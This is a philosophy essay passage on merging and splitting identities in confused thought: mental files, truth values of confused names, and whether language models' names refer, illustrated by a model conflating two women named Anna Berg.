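Goodman doubts that falsely believing two things are one explains much about confusing them. She discusses Unnsteinsson's case of a father who buys his daughter two identical teddy bears and secretly swaps them so that he can wash one while she plays with the other. The girl calls her bear Malcolm and thinks that Malcolm sleeps in every day until she gets home from daycare. Goodman is willing to grant that the girl implicitly believes one bear is the other, but denies that this belief explains why she combines what she learned from the two bears.

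Unnsteinsson starts with people who are not confused. A colleague who knows that the chemist holds patents and has written a textbook can infer that some patent holder has written a textbook. An account of confusion should explain why this inference works, and Unnsteinsson's answer is that the colleague implicitly and truly believes that the chemist is the chemist. A reader who has merged the chemist with a skater makes a similar inference, from the patents and the skating title to the conclusion that some patent holder is a national champion. On this account, the reader does so because of a false belief that the chemist is the skater.

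Goodman answers with an argument from John Campbell. Someone who believes that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and that George Eliot came from Nuneaton may conclude that the author of *Middlemarch* came from Nuneaton. If we replace the second "George Eliot" with "Mary Ann Evans", the novelist's real name, the conclusion no longer follows, even though both premises are still about the same woman.

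For an argument to work, its thoughts must at some point be marked as being about the same thing, as they are in language when we repeat a name. Adding an unstated premise, "George Eliot is George Eliot", to the argument with one name would not remove this need. Adding "George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans" repairs the argument with two names, but adding "George Eliot is George Eliot" does not. Yet if all that matters is whom a premise is about and what it says of her, these two premises are equivalent, since each says of one woman that she is herself. So the useful premise must also connect to the other premises, and adding another identity premise to make that connection would only raise the same question about how it connects to them.

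In the Frege model, the implicit belief can connect the other beliefs only if it carries such a mark. But if it does, ordinary beliefs could presumably carry the mark too. The colleague's beliefs about the patents and the textbook would then be connected directly, without the further belief that the chemist is the chemist. Goodman concludes that this favors theories based on concepts, because using the same concept twice can serve as the mark.

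Philosophers have several names for this connection. Krista Lawlor calls it "coreferential purport", meaning that a thinker's thoughts seem to the thinker to be about the same thing. In her terms, the merged reader's thoughts about patents and skating have this purport, but it is mistaken. Unnsteinsson cites her work on cases where neither of two people is the dominant source of somebody's information, and notes that she and Camp both concentrate on merging and leave splitting aside.

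Unnsteinsson (2024), in *Inference and identity*, agrees that whom a belief is about does not fully explain why an inference is valid, but argues that identity beliefs are part of the explanation. People who infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q" don't need a further premise that such inferences are allowed, because they follow a rule built into the way they think. Similarly, he says, the belief that *a* is *b* may be an explicit premise or built into the system, and neither option leads to a regress. He also says that "*a* is *b*" and "*a* is *a*" can differ in structure even when they concern the same object, because only the second repeats a component.

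Unnsteinsson tests whether the identity belief matters by asking what would happen if only that belief changed. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent works at the *Daily Planet*. She has no good reason to conclude that somebody at the newspaper can fly, but she would have one if she also believed that Superman and Clark Kent were the same man. Unnsteinsson also uses this point against the rival theory. A concept's function is to track *x* and *y* together only if *x* is *y*, and to keep them apart if they are different. In his view, we can therefore explain what concepts do in terms of beliefs about identity, and not the other way round.

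The appeal to rules seems to stop the regress, but it makes the two positions hard to tell apart, because a "belief" that may be a structural feature of the mind looks much like the mark Goodman asks for. Unnsteinsson's best reason for still calling it a belief is that people revise it in response to evidence, whereas they don't revise the rules of logic when they learn a new fact. Goodman can best resist calling it a belief by pointing out that the reader who merged the two women would reason the same way even if he had never considered whether there was one woman or two.

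Unnsteinsson also allows that someone's reasoning may not match his explicit beliefs about identity. A reader might sincerely say that the chemist and the skater are the same woman, but never credit the chemist with the title or the skater with the patents. He has a false belief about identity, but his other beliefs about the two women remain separate. His answer to the direct question "Are they the same person?" would therefore mislead anyone looking for a merger.

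### One merged file or two linked files

Some of this dispute goes away once we distinguish two ways a person can take two people to be one. Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, recounts P. F. Strawson's 1974 picture of the mind as a machine with a card for each thing it can identify. When the machine learns that a chemist has won a prize, it adds the prize to her card. When it learns that one person taught another, it writes a cross-reference on each person's card. When it learns that two cards concern the same person, it makes a new card with both names and all the information, then throws the old cards away.

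Strawson wanted to explain how learning that Hesperus is Phosphorus can be informative. On his picture, someone who learns this ends up with fewer cards and often fewer entries, because the machine drops duplicates. This is efficient if the two cards concern one thing. But if the machine combines them by mistake, it destroys the only record of which card each entry was on.

A more cautious machine could keep both cards and write "same person as the other card" on each, making them *linked files*. Suppose a reader has one card with seven facts about Anna Berg the chemist and another with five facts about Anna Berg the skater, and links them because he thinks the chemist used to skate. If asked whether the chemist ever won a national title, he follows the link and says yes, as does a reader who has all twelve facts on one card. Their answers may match as long as neither doubts that there is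 only one Anna Berg.

The difference shows when the readers learn that the chemist and the skater are two people. The reader with linked cards crosses out the link and still has seven facts on one card and five on the other. The reader with a merged card has to divide up twelve entries. He may guess correctly that the patents belong with the chemist and the knee injury with the skater, but the childhood in Tromsø could belong to either. If he remembers reading about it in a sports magazine, he can still put it in the right place. Merged facts can therefore sometimes be separated, but he needs a further clue for each one.

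If both women lived in Bergen for a time, the merged card may also list "lived in Bergen" only once. A reader who later splits the card can't tell from that entry whether one or both women lived there. Linked cards keep a separate entry for each woman.

Even with linked files, removing the link does not always remove the errors it caused. While the reader believed in the link, he may have inferred that the chemist took up research because an injury ended her skating career, and written this on the chemist's card. If he later crosses out the link, that sentence stays on the card. To correct it, he has to remember that he inferred it, and from what.

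A person can end up with a merged file in two ways. He might start with two files and combine them when he comes to believe that they are about one person. The Frege model describes this mistake well, because he once had separate ways of thinking about the two women and believed that the chemist was the skater. But once he has discarded the original files, he may no longer be able to express the belief that led him to combine them. Or he may never have opened a second file, like the girl with the bears or the acquaintance of the twins. The objection from Camp and Millikan fits this second case best.

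John Perry's version of the card analogy shows how the second kind of merger can begin. On the first day of class, a teacher writes a card for each student, noting that one is blonde, studies psychology and comes from Ottumwa. At the next lecture he uses the card to recognise her and asks about Ottumwa. If he asked the wrong blonde psychology student, he would have misidentified her, and she could correct him. But if she mentioned her sister and he added that to the card, he would start to collect information about two people on one card. If he did this often enough, the misidentification would become a merger.

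Linked files need something like an explicit identity belief, since nothing else joins them. The objection about missing representations does not apply to them, because the thinker has two representations. With a merged file, the thinker can combine the facts without such a belief. Kent Bach, another philosopher who used the file analogy, suggested that a merged file still gives the thinker identity beliefs. He thought it psychologically implausible that a person stores a separate identity belief for each pair of facts about an old school friend. He said that keeping all the facts in one file amounts to having those beliefs.

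Bach's proposal implies that a reader who keeps all twelve facts about the merged Anna Berg in one file has 35 false identity beliefs, although he made only one mistake. The twelve facts form 66 pairs. In 31 of these, both facts come from texts about the same woman, and in the other 35, one comes from texts about each woman. The reader can't correct the false beliefs one at a time, which fits the idea that the file itself needs repair.

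### Filing without files

These cards may not correspond to anything in a mind. Goodman and Gray argue in *Mental Filing* that minds do file information, in the sense that they treat some pieces of it as being about the same thing. But they argue that this need not involve a file, meaning an object that contains the information.

They think the container metaphor creates puzzles of its own. If believing that the chemist holds patents means having "holds patents" in a file on the chemist, the file contains the belief. But file theorists also treat the file as the mind's way of referring to the chemist, which makes it part of the belief. The belief would then be inside one of its own parts. It is also unclear where to put a belief about two people. The belief that the chemist taught a student could go in the chemist's file, the student's file or both, and if it goes in both, it could count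 as one belief or two.

Another puzzle is what makes a file the same file over time. François Recanati, whose theory is their main target, originally said that each file depends on one channel of information, such as watching an object continuously. Suppose a birdwatcher follows a bird without a break, notices first its yellow bill and then its tail, and concludes that it is a yellow-billed cuckoo. Her continuous view gives her good reason to combine the two observations. A week later, she recognises the same bird, sees that it is healthy and concludes that some yellow-billed cuckoo is healthy. She reasons in the same way as before, but her information has now come through two channels, so on Recanati's original rule it would be in two files and she should not be able to combine it so directly. He has since allowed files to last longer.

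Goodman and Gray, in *Mental Filing, Continued…*, propose replacing files with a relation between beliefs called *coordination*. In their example, two people both believe that George Eliot was an author and that she came from Nuneaton. The first would use the name "George Eliot" to express both beliefs, while the second would use "Mary Ann Evans" for one of them. Only the first person is entitled to infer directly that some author came from Nuneaton, because only her beliefs are coordinated. Goodman and Gray hold that coordination is a basic relation between beliefs, so it does not require a shared component or container. Strawson's own alternative to his cards suits this idea. It is a map on which each person is a dot, like a station on a railway map, with facts on the lines that lead from it.

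Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, replies that this leaves out the cause. People are disposed to combine some pieces of information without asking whether they concern the same thing, and something in the mind must produce that disposition. Clarke calls whatever produces it a file. A mental file leads people to treat the facts in it as being about one thing, just as an office folder leads anyone who opens it to take its papers to be about one client. Anyone who denies that there are mental files in this sense would have to say either that people have no such dispositions or that nothing causes them.

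Clarke's files are easier to accept because Clarke assumes little about them. They need not look like containers in the brain, and they do not themselves represent anyone, so the puzzle of how a belief could be inside its own part does not arise. Tałasiewicz (2022), in *Files are mental particulars*, also defends files against Goodman and Gray, and denies that a properly interpreted theory has the problems they describe. But Goodman and Gray ask for more than a cause. They say that if information really is stored in files, there should be psychological processes that respond to the file structure, and that philosophers who believe in files have mostly avoided saying what those processes are.

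The distinction between merged and linked files survives whoever wins this argument. Without files, we can say that a reader has merged the two women if he combines facts about the chemist and the skater directly, and has linked them if he does so only by way of a belief that they are the same. This is useful for language models, since an examiner can ask how facts combine without first locating a file. (What questions would reveal the difference is a separate problem.)

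### Does splitting do the same damage?

In his 2022 book *Talking About*, Unnsteinsson uses the Frege model to explain how confusion interferes with reference. When we use a name, we normally want our listeners to work out whom we mean. A speaker who has merged two people directs listeners towards both, when the name is supposed to direct them towards one. Unnsteinsson says that splitting one person into two also stops a name from working properly. Goodman finds this odd, because Lois Lane seems perfectly able to talk about Clark Kent.

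Radulescu (2025), in *Separatory Confusion Does Not Corrupt*, accepts the claim about merging but rejects the one about splitting. Suppose the girl with the two bears called her toy Bill, and years later says, "I really loved Bill." She played with both bears equally, so there is no reason to think "Bill" refers to one rather than the other. She did love both, but she meant to talk about the only brown bear she ever had, and there was no such bear because she had two. Radulescu concludes that she refers to nothing.

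Even a merger does no harm when only one of the two people matters to the conversation. In Radulescu's example, an art critic has confused the painter Francis Bacon with the philosopher of the same name, about whom the critic knows almost nothing. When the critic compares a contemporary painter's style with Bacon's, he is plainly talking about Bacon the painter. Likewise, a chemist who has picked up one stray fact about the skater could presumably still discuss Anna Berg's catalysts with a colleague.

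Radulescu's example of splitting is Kripke's Peter, who thinks that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are two men. Peter meets the politician and tells him that Paderewski is his favourite pianist. Unnsteinsson says that Peter's intentions conflict, because he intends to refer to Paderewski and also intends not to refer to the man in front of him, who is Paderewski. Radulescu replies that this would prove too much, since someone who thinks the Earth is flat presumably intends not to refer to a sphere, yet Unnsteinsson agrees that he succeeds in referring to the Earth.

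Unnsteinsson also argues that a speaker like Lois gives her listeners bad evidence, since she directs their attention to a man and away from him at the same time. Radulescu replies that listeners can still tell whom she means. If Lois says that she finds Clark Kent boring, a listener who knows he is Superman will understand her and allow for her mistake. Her editor, who shares the mistake, will also think of Clark Kent. Radulescu admits that the informed listener might only be repairing a defective statement, but leaves it to Unnsteinsson to show that this is what happens.

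Unnsteinsson also argues that if everybody had false beliefs about which thing was the Earth, the name could never have come into regular use. Radulescu finds this plausible for merging but not for splitting. Almost everyone who knows of Superman and Clark Kent takes them to be two men, yet people use both names without difficulty.

Their last disagreement is about marriage. Lois refuses Clark Kent's proposal and then marries Superman. Unnsteinsson thinks it is hard to say whom, if anyone, she has married, and compares reference to marriage because both require consent to one particular person. Radulescu thinks she consents to marry the man beside her, even though she is badly wrong about him, but he allows that reasonable people could disagree.

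Radulescu has the stronger argument about ordinary uses of a name. A reader who wrongly thinks that "Dr A. Berg" and "Anna Berg the chemist" are two women can still say true and false things about Berg under either name, because all his information comes from her. If Radulescu is right, this also gives reason to doubt the Frege model. Splitting and merging both involve a false belief about identity, but only merging leaves it unclear whom the speaker is talking about, so the false belief can't explain the difference. It is unclear because a speaker who merges two people uses one name for information from both, which is the fault that Millikan described.

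## Can a statement made with a merged name be true or false?

When it is unclear which of two women a speaker means, it is also unclear whether his statement is true. Suppose a reader who has merged the two Anna Bergs says, "Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø." The statement is true of the skater and false of the chemist, and he has no separate idea of either. Philosophers disagree about whether such a statement is true, false, both or neither. The answer matters to anyone checking a model's claims against sources, who must mark each claim right or wrong.

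### Fred and his ants

Camp's *Confusion* (2002) discusses a man called Fred who buys an ant colony. The shop owner tells him that every colony has many small ants and one big one, so Fred calls his big ant "Charley". In fact the colony has two big ants, Ant A and Ant B. Frost-Arnold's *Free Logic* (2024) adds that Fred never sees them together and interacts with both equally. Neither ant is therefore the dominant source of his beliefs about Charley.

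Fred can't tell us which of the two ants he means by "Charley", because he has no words or thoughts that separate them. This makes "Charley" different from an ordinary ambiguous name like "Paris", which names both the French capital and a town in Texas. A speaker who says "Paris" knows which one she means, and can say "Paris, Texas" if we misunderstand her.

Camp's main objection to treating "Charley" as ambiguous is that it unfairly faults Fred's reasoning. In *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, Frost-Arnold and Beebe illustrate this with a day on which Ant A eats only a grape and Ant B eats only a raisin. Fred sees both meals and concludes that Charley ate a grape and a raisin. If "Charley" refers to Ant A in one premise and to Ant B in the other, Fred has equivocated, meaning he has used a word in two senses within one argument. He would make the same error whenever he combined facts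 about the two ants. Camp thinks Fred is wrong about his ants but reasons as well as anyone with only one big ant would.

Camp concludes that when we call Fred confused, we are deciding to judge his reasoning by a charitable standard. This standard counts an argument as valid if we would accept one of the same form from somebody who was not confused. On his view, we are not describing Fred's mind, so Camp rejects the idea that confusion is a false belief or any other mental state.

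MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, sets out Camp's case against truth values in three steps:

1. The usual ways of giving truth values to Fred's statements make his arguments invalid or weak.
2. Charity requires us to count those arguments as valid or strong.
3. We should therefore not call his statements true or false, even "Charley is an ant".

MacFarlane agrees that Fred's statements have no truth value, but thinks Camp has not justified the appeal to charity, because we can excuse a reasoner without approving his arguments. Someone may reasonably rely on a form of argument that fails only in a few obscure cases, and a flat-earther can reason badly using valid syllogisms. So we could say that Fred's arguments are invalid but that he is not to blame.

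Camp had considered this answer and compared it to calling someone rational because he is too stupid to notice fallacies. He imagines a person who combines what a poker manual and a medical guide say about a "flush". We would call this person an incompetent reasoner, even if the mistake was innocent. MacFarlane replies that the person's real fault is using a word without knowing what it means, which Fred does not do.

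MacFarlane has a different reason for denying that Fred equivocates. Fred takes himself to be using one name whenever he says "Charley", and he has one mental file for information from two ants. He would be equivocating only if he had two files and kept putting facts in the wrong one. This reason is better than Camp's because it doesn't depend on how kindly we want to treat Fred. It also applies directly to the reader who has one file for both Anna Bergs.

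### How can an argument be valid if nothing in it is true?

Logic textbooks define a valid argument as one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Camp needs another definition because he thinks none of Fred's statements is true or false. He also wants a standard that a confused person would still have reason to care about after learning of the confusion.

His solution is to imagine two experts, Sam and Sal, who each take the confused name in a different, unconfused way. For "Anna Berg", let Sam take the name to mean the chemist and Sal take it to mean the skater. They investigate each simple statement and answer yes or no, or give no answer. Their answers determine one of four values:

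- **Y** if at least one of them says yes and neither says no.
- **N** if at least one of them says no and neither says yes.
- **Y&N** if one says yes and the other says no.
- **?** if neither gives an answer.

A statement with the value Y&N has both a yes and a no. Camp takes the rules for compound statements from the logician Nuel Belnap. "Not" swaps yes and no. A statement with "and" has a yes if both parts have a yes, and a no if either part has a no. A statement with "or" has a yes if either part has a yes, and a no if both parts have a no.

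An argument is valid if it meets two conditions whatever the experts answer. If every premise has a yes, the conclusion must have one too, and if no premise has a no, the conclusion must not have one either.

The merged reader might reason like this:

1. Anna Berg holds patents. (Sam says yes and Sal says no, so the value is Y&N.)
2. Anna Berg won a national title. (Sam says no and Sal says yes, so the value is Y&N.)
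3. Therefore, Anna Berg holds patents and won a national title. (Both parts have a yes and a no, so the value is Y&N.)

Both premises have a yes, and so does the conclusion. The same holds for any two statements joined by "and", so the argument is valid. But suppose the reader inferred "Anna Berg holds patents and is a dentist" from "Anna Berg holds patents", when neither woman is a dentist. The premise has the value Y&N and the conclusion N, so this argument is invalid. Camp can distinguish good reasoning from bad without calling any of the statements true or false.

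MacFarlane points out a problem with cases like the valid argument above. If we asked Sam and Sal whether Anna Berg holds patents and won a national title, both would say no, Sam because the chemist never won a title and Sal because the skater has no patents. The conclusion should have the value N, but Belnap's rules give it Y&N, because they combine Sam's yes about the patents with Sal's yes about the title. Camp noticed this and accepted it. MacFarlane thinks he shouldn't have, because a confused person was supposed to care about these values as records of good advice, and neither expert would advise that person to accept this conclusion.

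One repair would be to record which expert gave which answer. Camp rules this out because he thinks the values must not carry information that distinguishes the two objects. MacFarlane sees no good reason for that restriction, though he finds the repaired system ugly, especially with more than two experts.

Camp's logic also rules out a form of argument that unconfused people use safely. Suppose the reader argues that Anna Berg either holds patents or is a dentist, that she does not hold patents, and that she is therefore a dentist. Both premises have the value Y&N but the conclusion has the value N, so the argument is invalid by Camp's definition. This is awkward for Camp, who wanted to approve any reasoning we would accept from an unconfused person.

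MacFarlane tentatively suggests replacing the experts' values with truth from a perspective. "Anna Berg" refers to the chemist from one perspective and to the skater from another. An argument is valid if, from every perspective, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. "Anna Berg holds patents and won a national title" is then false from both perspectives, and the argument about the dentist is valid again. MacFarlane admits he still has to explain what truth from a perspective is and why a confused reasoner should care about it.

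### Field's partial denotation

Hartry Field had dealt with a similar problem in physics in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newtonian physicists used one word, "mass", where special relativity has two quantities. Relativistic mass is a body's total energy divided by the speed of light squared. Proper mass is calculated the same way but leaves out the energy of the body's motion. Field argued that the Newtonian word *partially denotes* each quantity and determinately refers to neither.

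A Newtonian could still say true things about mass. Frost-Arnold's example is that the Earth's mass is less than the Sun's, which is true of both proper mass and relativistic mass. The claim that the Earth's mass is greater than Jupiter's is false of both. But if a Newtonian said that a body's mass stays the same when its velocity changes, the statement would be true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass. On Field's account, that statement is neither true nor false.

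Field's rule considers every way of assigning one referent to the confused term. A sentence is true if it is true on every assignment, false if it is false on every assignment, and otherwise neither. Logicians call this method *supervaluation*. If "Anna Berg" partially denotes the chemist and the skater, there are two assignments, and we can work out the merged reader's statements:

- **"Anna Berg is Norwegian."** Both women are Norwegian, so this is true.
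- **"Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø."** This is true of the skater and false of the chemist, so it is neither true nor false.
- **"Anna Berg holds patents and won a national title."** The chemist has no title and the skater has no patents, so this is false.

The conjunction is false even though neither half is false alone. Similarly, "Anna Berg grew up in Oslo or in Tromsø" is true, although neither half is true alone. These results require the name to stand for the same woman throughout the sentence. If we could assign the name to the chemist for the patents and to the skater for the title, the conjunction would be true on that assignment.

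We can now also judge "The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø" if we read it as "Anna Berg is a chemist and grew up in Tromsø". Neither woman is a chemist who grew up in Tromsø, so the sentence is false. It would also be false if the model had not merged the two women and had only made a mistake about the chemist.

Frost-Arnold finds a sentence that the simple version of Field's rule gets wrong. If "Anna Berg" stands for the chemist, exactly one person is Anna Berg, and the same holds if it stands for the skater. "Exactly one person is Anna Berg" is therefore true under the rule, even though believing it is the reader's mistake. Frost-Arnold's solution is a special rule for identity that takes priority over the assignments. Under this rule, "is Anna Berg" is false of each woman, so "Exactly one person is Anna Berg" is false. But "Someone is Anna Berg" is then false too, which is odd if the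 problem was that the name had two bearers.

Krista Lawlor objects that Field's method gives up on understanding the confused person. Fred thinks there is one big ant, but we judge his beliefs by our own view that there are two. In *A new kind of semantics for confusion*, Frost-Arnold (2011) tries to answer this objection by giving "Charley" its own referent, a nonexistent amalgam of the two ants. It is hard to say what this amalgam would be. If it were the two ants together as one object, "Charley has twelve legs" would be true. Lawlor's objection matters less for checking facts, where we want to know how things are, not how they seem to the speaker.

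Camp objects that Fred has no reason to care about a standard of reasoning that mentions two ants he can't tell apart. MacFarlane doubts this, since a confused person still has reason to care about whatever objects really exist, but he thinks defenders of Field's method need to give Camp a fuller answer. They can at least accept the same arguments as MacFarlane by requiring the conclusion to be true on every assignment that makes the premises true. The remaining difference is that Field would call "Anna Berg is Norwegian" true outright, whereas MacFarlane would say only that it is true from both perspectives.

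### A name that refers to nobody

A simpler view is that a merged name does not refer at all. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap required every genuine name to pick out exactly one thing. According to Frost-Arnold, François Recanati holds that someone who uses one mental file for two objects refers to neither, and that the resulting statements are neither true nor false. Frost-Arnold wonders whether such a person fails to have any thought. It is hard to believe that the reader who merged the Anna Bergs says nothing true when he calls Anna Berg Norwegian, since every Anna Berg he has read about is Norwegian.

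Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Mark Sainsbury, treat simple statements with empty names as false. An example of an empty name is "Vulcan", which astronomers gave to a planet that turned out not to exist. Frost-Arnold and Beebe consider extending the idea to confused names. Every simple statement with a confused name would then be false, even "Anna Berg is Anna Berg". "Anna Berg is Norwegian" would also be false, so "Anna Berg is not Norwegian" would be true.

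| View | "Anna Berg is Norwegian" | "Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø" | "Anna Berg holds patents and won a national title" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | No truth value (Y) | No truth value (Y&N) | No truth value (Y&N) |
| MacFarlane | True from both perspectives | True from one perspective | False from both perspectives |
| Field | True | No truth value | False |
| No referent, no truth value | No truth value | No truth value | No truth value |
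| No referent, simple statements false | False | False | False |

Camp and Recanati both refuse to call any of these statements true or false, but Camp rejects the usual arguments, which rely on the name failing to refer. He can also use his experts' answers to treat the statement about nationality differently from the one about Tromsø.

Frost-Arnold and Beebe asked 214 undergraduates about Fred's ants and analysed the answers of the 79% who understood that Ant A and Ant B were different. Among these students, 82% said "Charley is an ant" was true, and only 9% said the name referred to nothing. These results count against Camp's view and the no-referent views as accounts of how people ordinarily judge such statements.

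Field's rule did well on that sentence but worse when the two ants differed. Some of the students read that Ant A was eating and Ant B was not, and then judged "Charley is eating now". Only 19% gave Field's answer, neither true nor false. A third said it was both, 21% said it was true, and most of the others could not tell.

The students' answers can't settle the question because they aren't very consistent. Nearly two-thirds said that "Charley" referred to only one of the ants, although nothing in the story favours either. 76% said that "Charley is Charley" was true, but only 63% said that "Charley is not Charley" was false.

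### Checking statements one at a time

Christina McLeish has proposed a more generous rule than Field's, which Frost-Arnold and Beebe also discuss. On her rule, a statement with a confused name is true if it is true on at least one assignment, and false only if it is false on all of them. "Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø" and "Anna Berg did not grow up in Tromsø" are then both true, which McLeish accepts. (David Lewis and Graham Priest would say that each statement is both true and false.) Her rule also makes "Anna Berg holds patents" and "Anna Berg won a national title" true, but their conjunction false.

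A fact-checker who looks up each statement separately may follow McLeish's rule without having heard of it. She searches for Anna Berg's patents and finds the chemist's, then searches for Anna Berg's national title and finds a sports page about the skater. If she checks the rest the same way, she will mark all twelve of the merged model's statements as correct, although no single person fits all of them.

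Someone who reads the biography may conclude that a Norwegian chemist with several patents was once a national skating champion. If there is no such chemist, this conclusion is false under any theory of confused names, because it doesn't contain the name "Anna Berg".

The same checker would give eight out of twelve to the model that made five ordinary mistakes about the chemist. Seven of the model's statements are true of the chemist, and an eighth, about growing up in Tromsø, happens to be true of the skater. The model that kept to a single real woman therefore scores lower than the model that described a woman who does not exist, which gets a perfect score.

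Applying a stricter theory to each statement separately would not be enough. If each of the merged model's twelve statements is true of only one of the women, then on Field's rule none of them is true or false, and only their conjunction is false. Camp's values help even less, because each statement has the value Y&N and so does the whole biography. This is the problem MacFarlane found in Camp's logic, and it affects the case a fact-checker needs to catch.

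A checker who knows about both women can compare all twelve statements with the chemist's life and then with the skater's. Each of the merged model's statements fits one woman or the other. Of the statements from the model with ordinary mistakes, seven fit the chemist, one fits the skater and four fit neither.

If the checker doesn't know that there are two women, she can still look for one person who fits several of the statements. Two statements picked at random from the merged biography are about different women about 53% of the time. Three statements picked at random cover both women about 80% of the time (175 of 220 combinations).

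Nobody fits the whole merged biography, but nobody fits the other model's biography either, so the lack of a match does not prove that a model merged two people. Four of the other model's five errors are false of both women, so a checker can catch them one at a time. The fifth, about Tromsø, passes only because it happens to be true of one of them. In the merged biography, five statements are false of the chemist but true of the same skater, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the model had only made mistakes about one woman.

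## Can a language model refer to anyone, or believe anything about them?

So far we have treated the model as if it were a human speaker, and a sceptic would object to this. If the name "Anna Berg" doesn't refer to anyone when a model uses it, then "The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø" can't be a mistake about the chemist, and the model can't have mistaken her for the skater.

The objection raises two separate questions, whether the words a model produces refer to anyone and whether anything inside the model is about anyone, as a person's beliefs are. The answers may differ. For example, the name on a gravestone refers to a dead woman, although the stone has no beliefs about her.

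### Words with a history

The usual reason for doubt is that a language model learns from text alone. It has never met or seen the people whose names it uses, and the arrangement of words on a page doesn't determine what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this reason is not good enough. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' trail means nothing, but Luke has made a false claim about Peano, since Gödel proved it.

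Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one false sentence about him, but his "Peano" still refers to Peano because of the name's history, as Kripke's theory holds. A model that learns the name from the same sentence gets it with the same history. The model's input is only text, but people had already used the words in that text to refer to things.

Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through messages on a screen. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. Izzy could also read about both Anna Bergs and merge them into one person, so knowing the world only through text doesn't rule out that mistake.

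Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the way that passes reference on. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they consider what membership might require. It might require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", which models may be able to do, since connections between words are what they learn best. It might also require intending to use words as the community does. Small children seem to have this intention without thinking about it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have it too, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

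This argument works best for a name with one bearer. The merged model's "Anna Berg" has two histories, one leading back to the chemist and the other to the skater. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, in this case including chemists and sports reporters. Because these two groups use the name for different people, a general intention to speak as others do would not determine which woman it refers to.

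In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag objects more broadly to relying on history. He thinks an explanation of why a word refers to one thing should also explain why it doesn't refer to another. He illustrates this kind of explanation with paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and his two friends don't, the fact that only John had untreated syphilis can explain the difference, even though it didn't make paresis certain.

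History can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, the liquid that fills the rivers of Hilary Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth, because people on Earth have never come across XYZ. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since everyone who has encountered water has also encountered the oxygen in it. Ostertag considers whether deferring to chemists would help, but chemists use the word differently for different purposes. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, whereas one studying isotopes may not. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that history alone determines which uses those are.

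Ostertag argues that Mandelkern and Linzen's answer to why "water" refers to H2O explains little, because oxygen has the same history. In Ostertag's view, this holds even if they only asked about H2O and did not set out to compare it with oxygen.

His objection is more pressing for namesakes than for water. Hardly anyone wonders whether "water" means oxygen, but we do want to know whether the merged model's "Anna Berg" refers to the chemist or the skater. Both women are in the history of the name, so we can't tell from that history alone. Ostertag points out that Kripke's own account included an intention to use the name with the same reference as the person one learned it from. He concludes that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't need them, but he doubts that either is true.

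### Design in place of intention

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to show that reference doesn't require intentions. He assumes that models have no mental states and asks why Kripke required a speaker who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Kripke wanted to exclude cases like someone hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to an aardvark. Koch thinks a speaker who learns a name must do something to continue the existing practice, and people do this by intending to. After that, it is enough that the speaker doesn't decide to use the name differently. People mostly use names without forming a new intention each time.

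Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the first intention. Developers build models to use words as the training texts use them, and a model can't decide to use "Napoleon" as a name for an aardvark. Its names therefore keep the reference they had in the texts. Koch claims this only for the words (semantic reference) and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anyone.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that a model may not do what its developers designed it to do. Models learn from statistics about which words occur together, which is apparently not how people learn names. They also can't do everything with words that people can. For example, a model that only processes text can't call a beach ball red because it sees the ball. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he never claimed models work like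 people. He argues that a person who couldn't apologise or give warnings could still use names, and that on Kripke's theory, using a name doesn't require being able to recognise its bearer.

This is a good answer for most names, but Green's distinction between design and performance matters when a model merges two people. The developers built the model to continue two practices of using "Anna Berg", one for a chemist and one for a skater, but the model has combined them. No text in the training data uses the name for a chemist who won a national skating title. Koch's argument therefore doesn't settle whom the merged name refers to, just as Kripke's theory didn't settle it for a speaker who follows both groups.

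Koch also adapts Evans's idea of the dominant source. He suggests that the information a model associates with a name is data about which words tend to occur near it. On his account, the name refers to whoever is the dominant source of the information that the writers of the training texts associate with it. This gives the right answer for "Peano". But the writers who mention Anna Berg form two groups, and neither is confused. The chemist is the dominant source for one group and the skater for the other, so the rule is incomplete unless it specifies which group counts.

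If we instead pool all the writers, and more of their information comes from the chemist, the model's "Anna Berg" refers to her everywhere, even in a conversation about skating. Every correct statement the model made about the skater would then count as a false statement about the chemist. Pooling would give this wrong result even for a model that kept the two women perfectly separate. To judge a merger, we would have to apply Evans's test to the information in the model, as he applied it to the information in one speaker's head.

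Green bases his own account on J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*. Someone performs a phatic act by producing words as grammatical words of a language, whether or not she knows what they mean. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding Swahili, and his words would still mean that the dog barks. He thinks models know enough grammar to perform such acts, so their words have their ordinary meanings.

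Koch objects that grammar is not enough. An English speaker whose cough happens to sound just like "go" hasn't used the word, because she didn't intend to. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and somebody he has never heard of turns out to be called that, he hasn't referred to that person. The second example is stronger because it shows that Green needs some link between a speaker's use of a name and the name's bearer. There are two such links in the case of Anna Berg.

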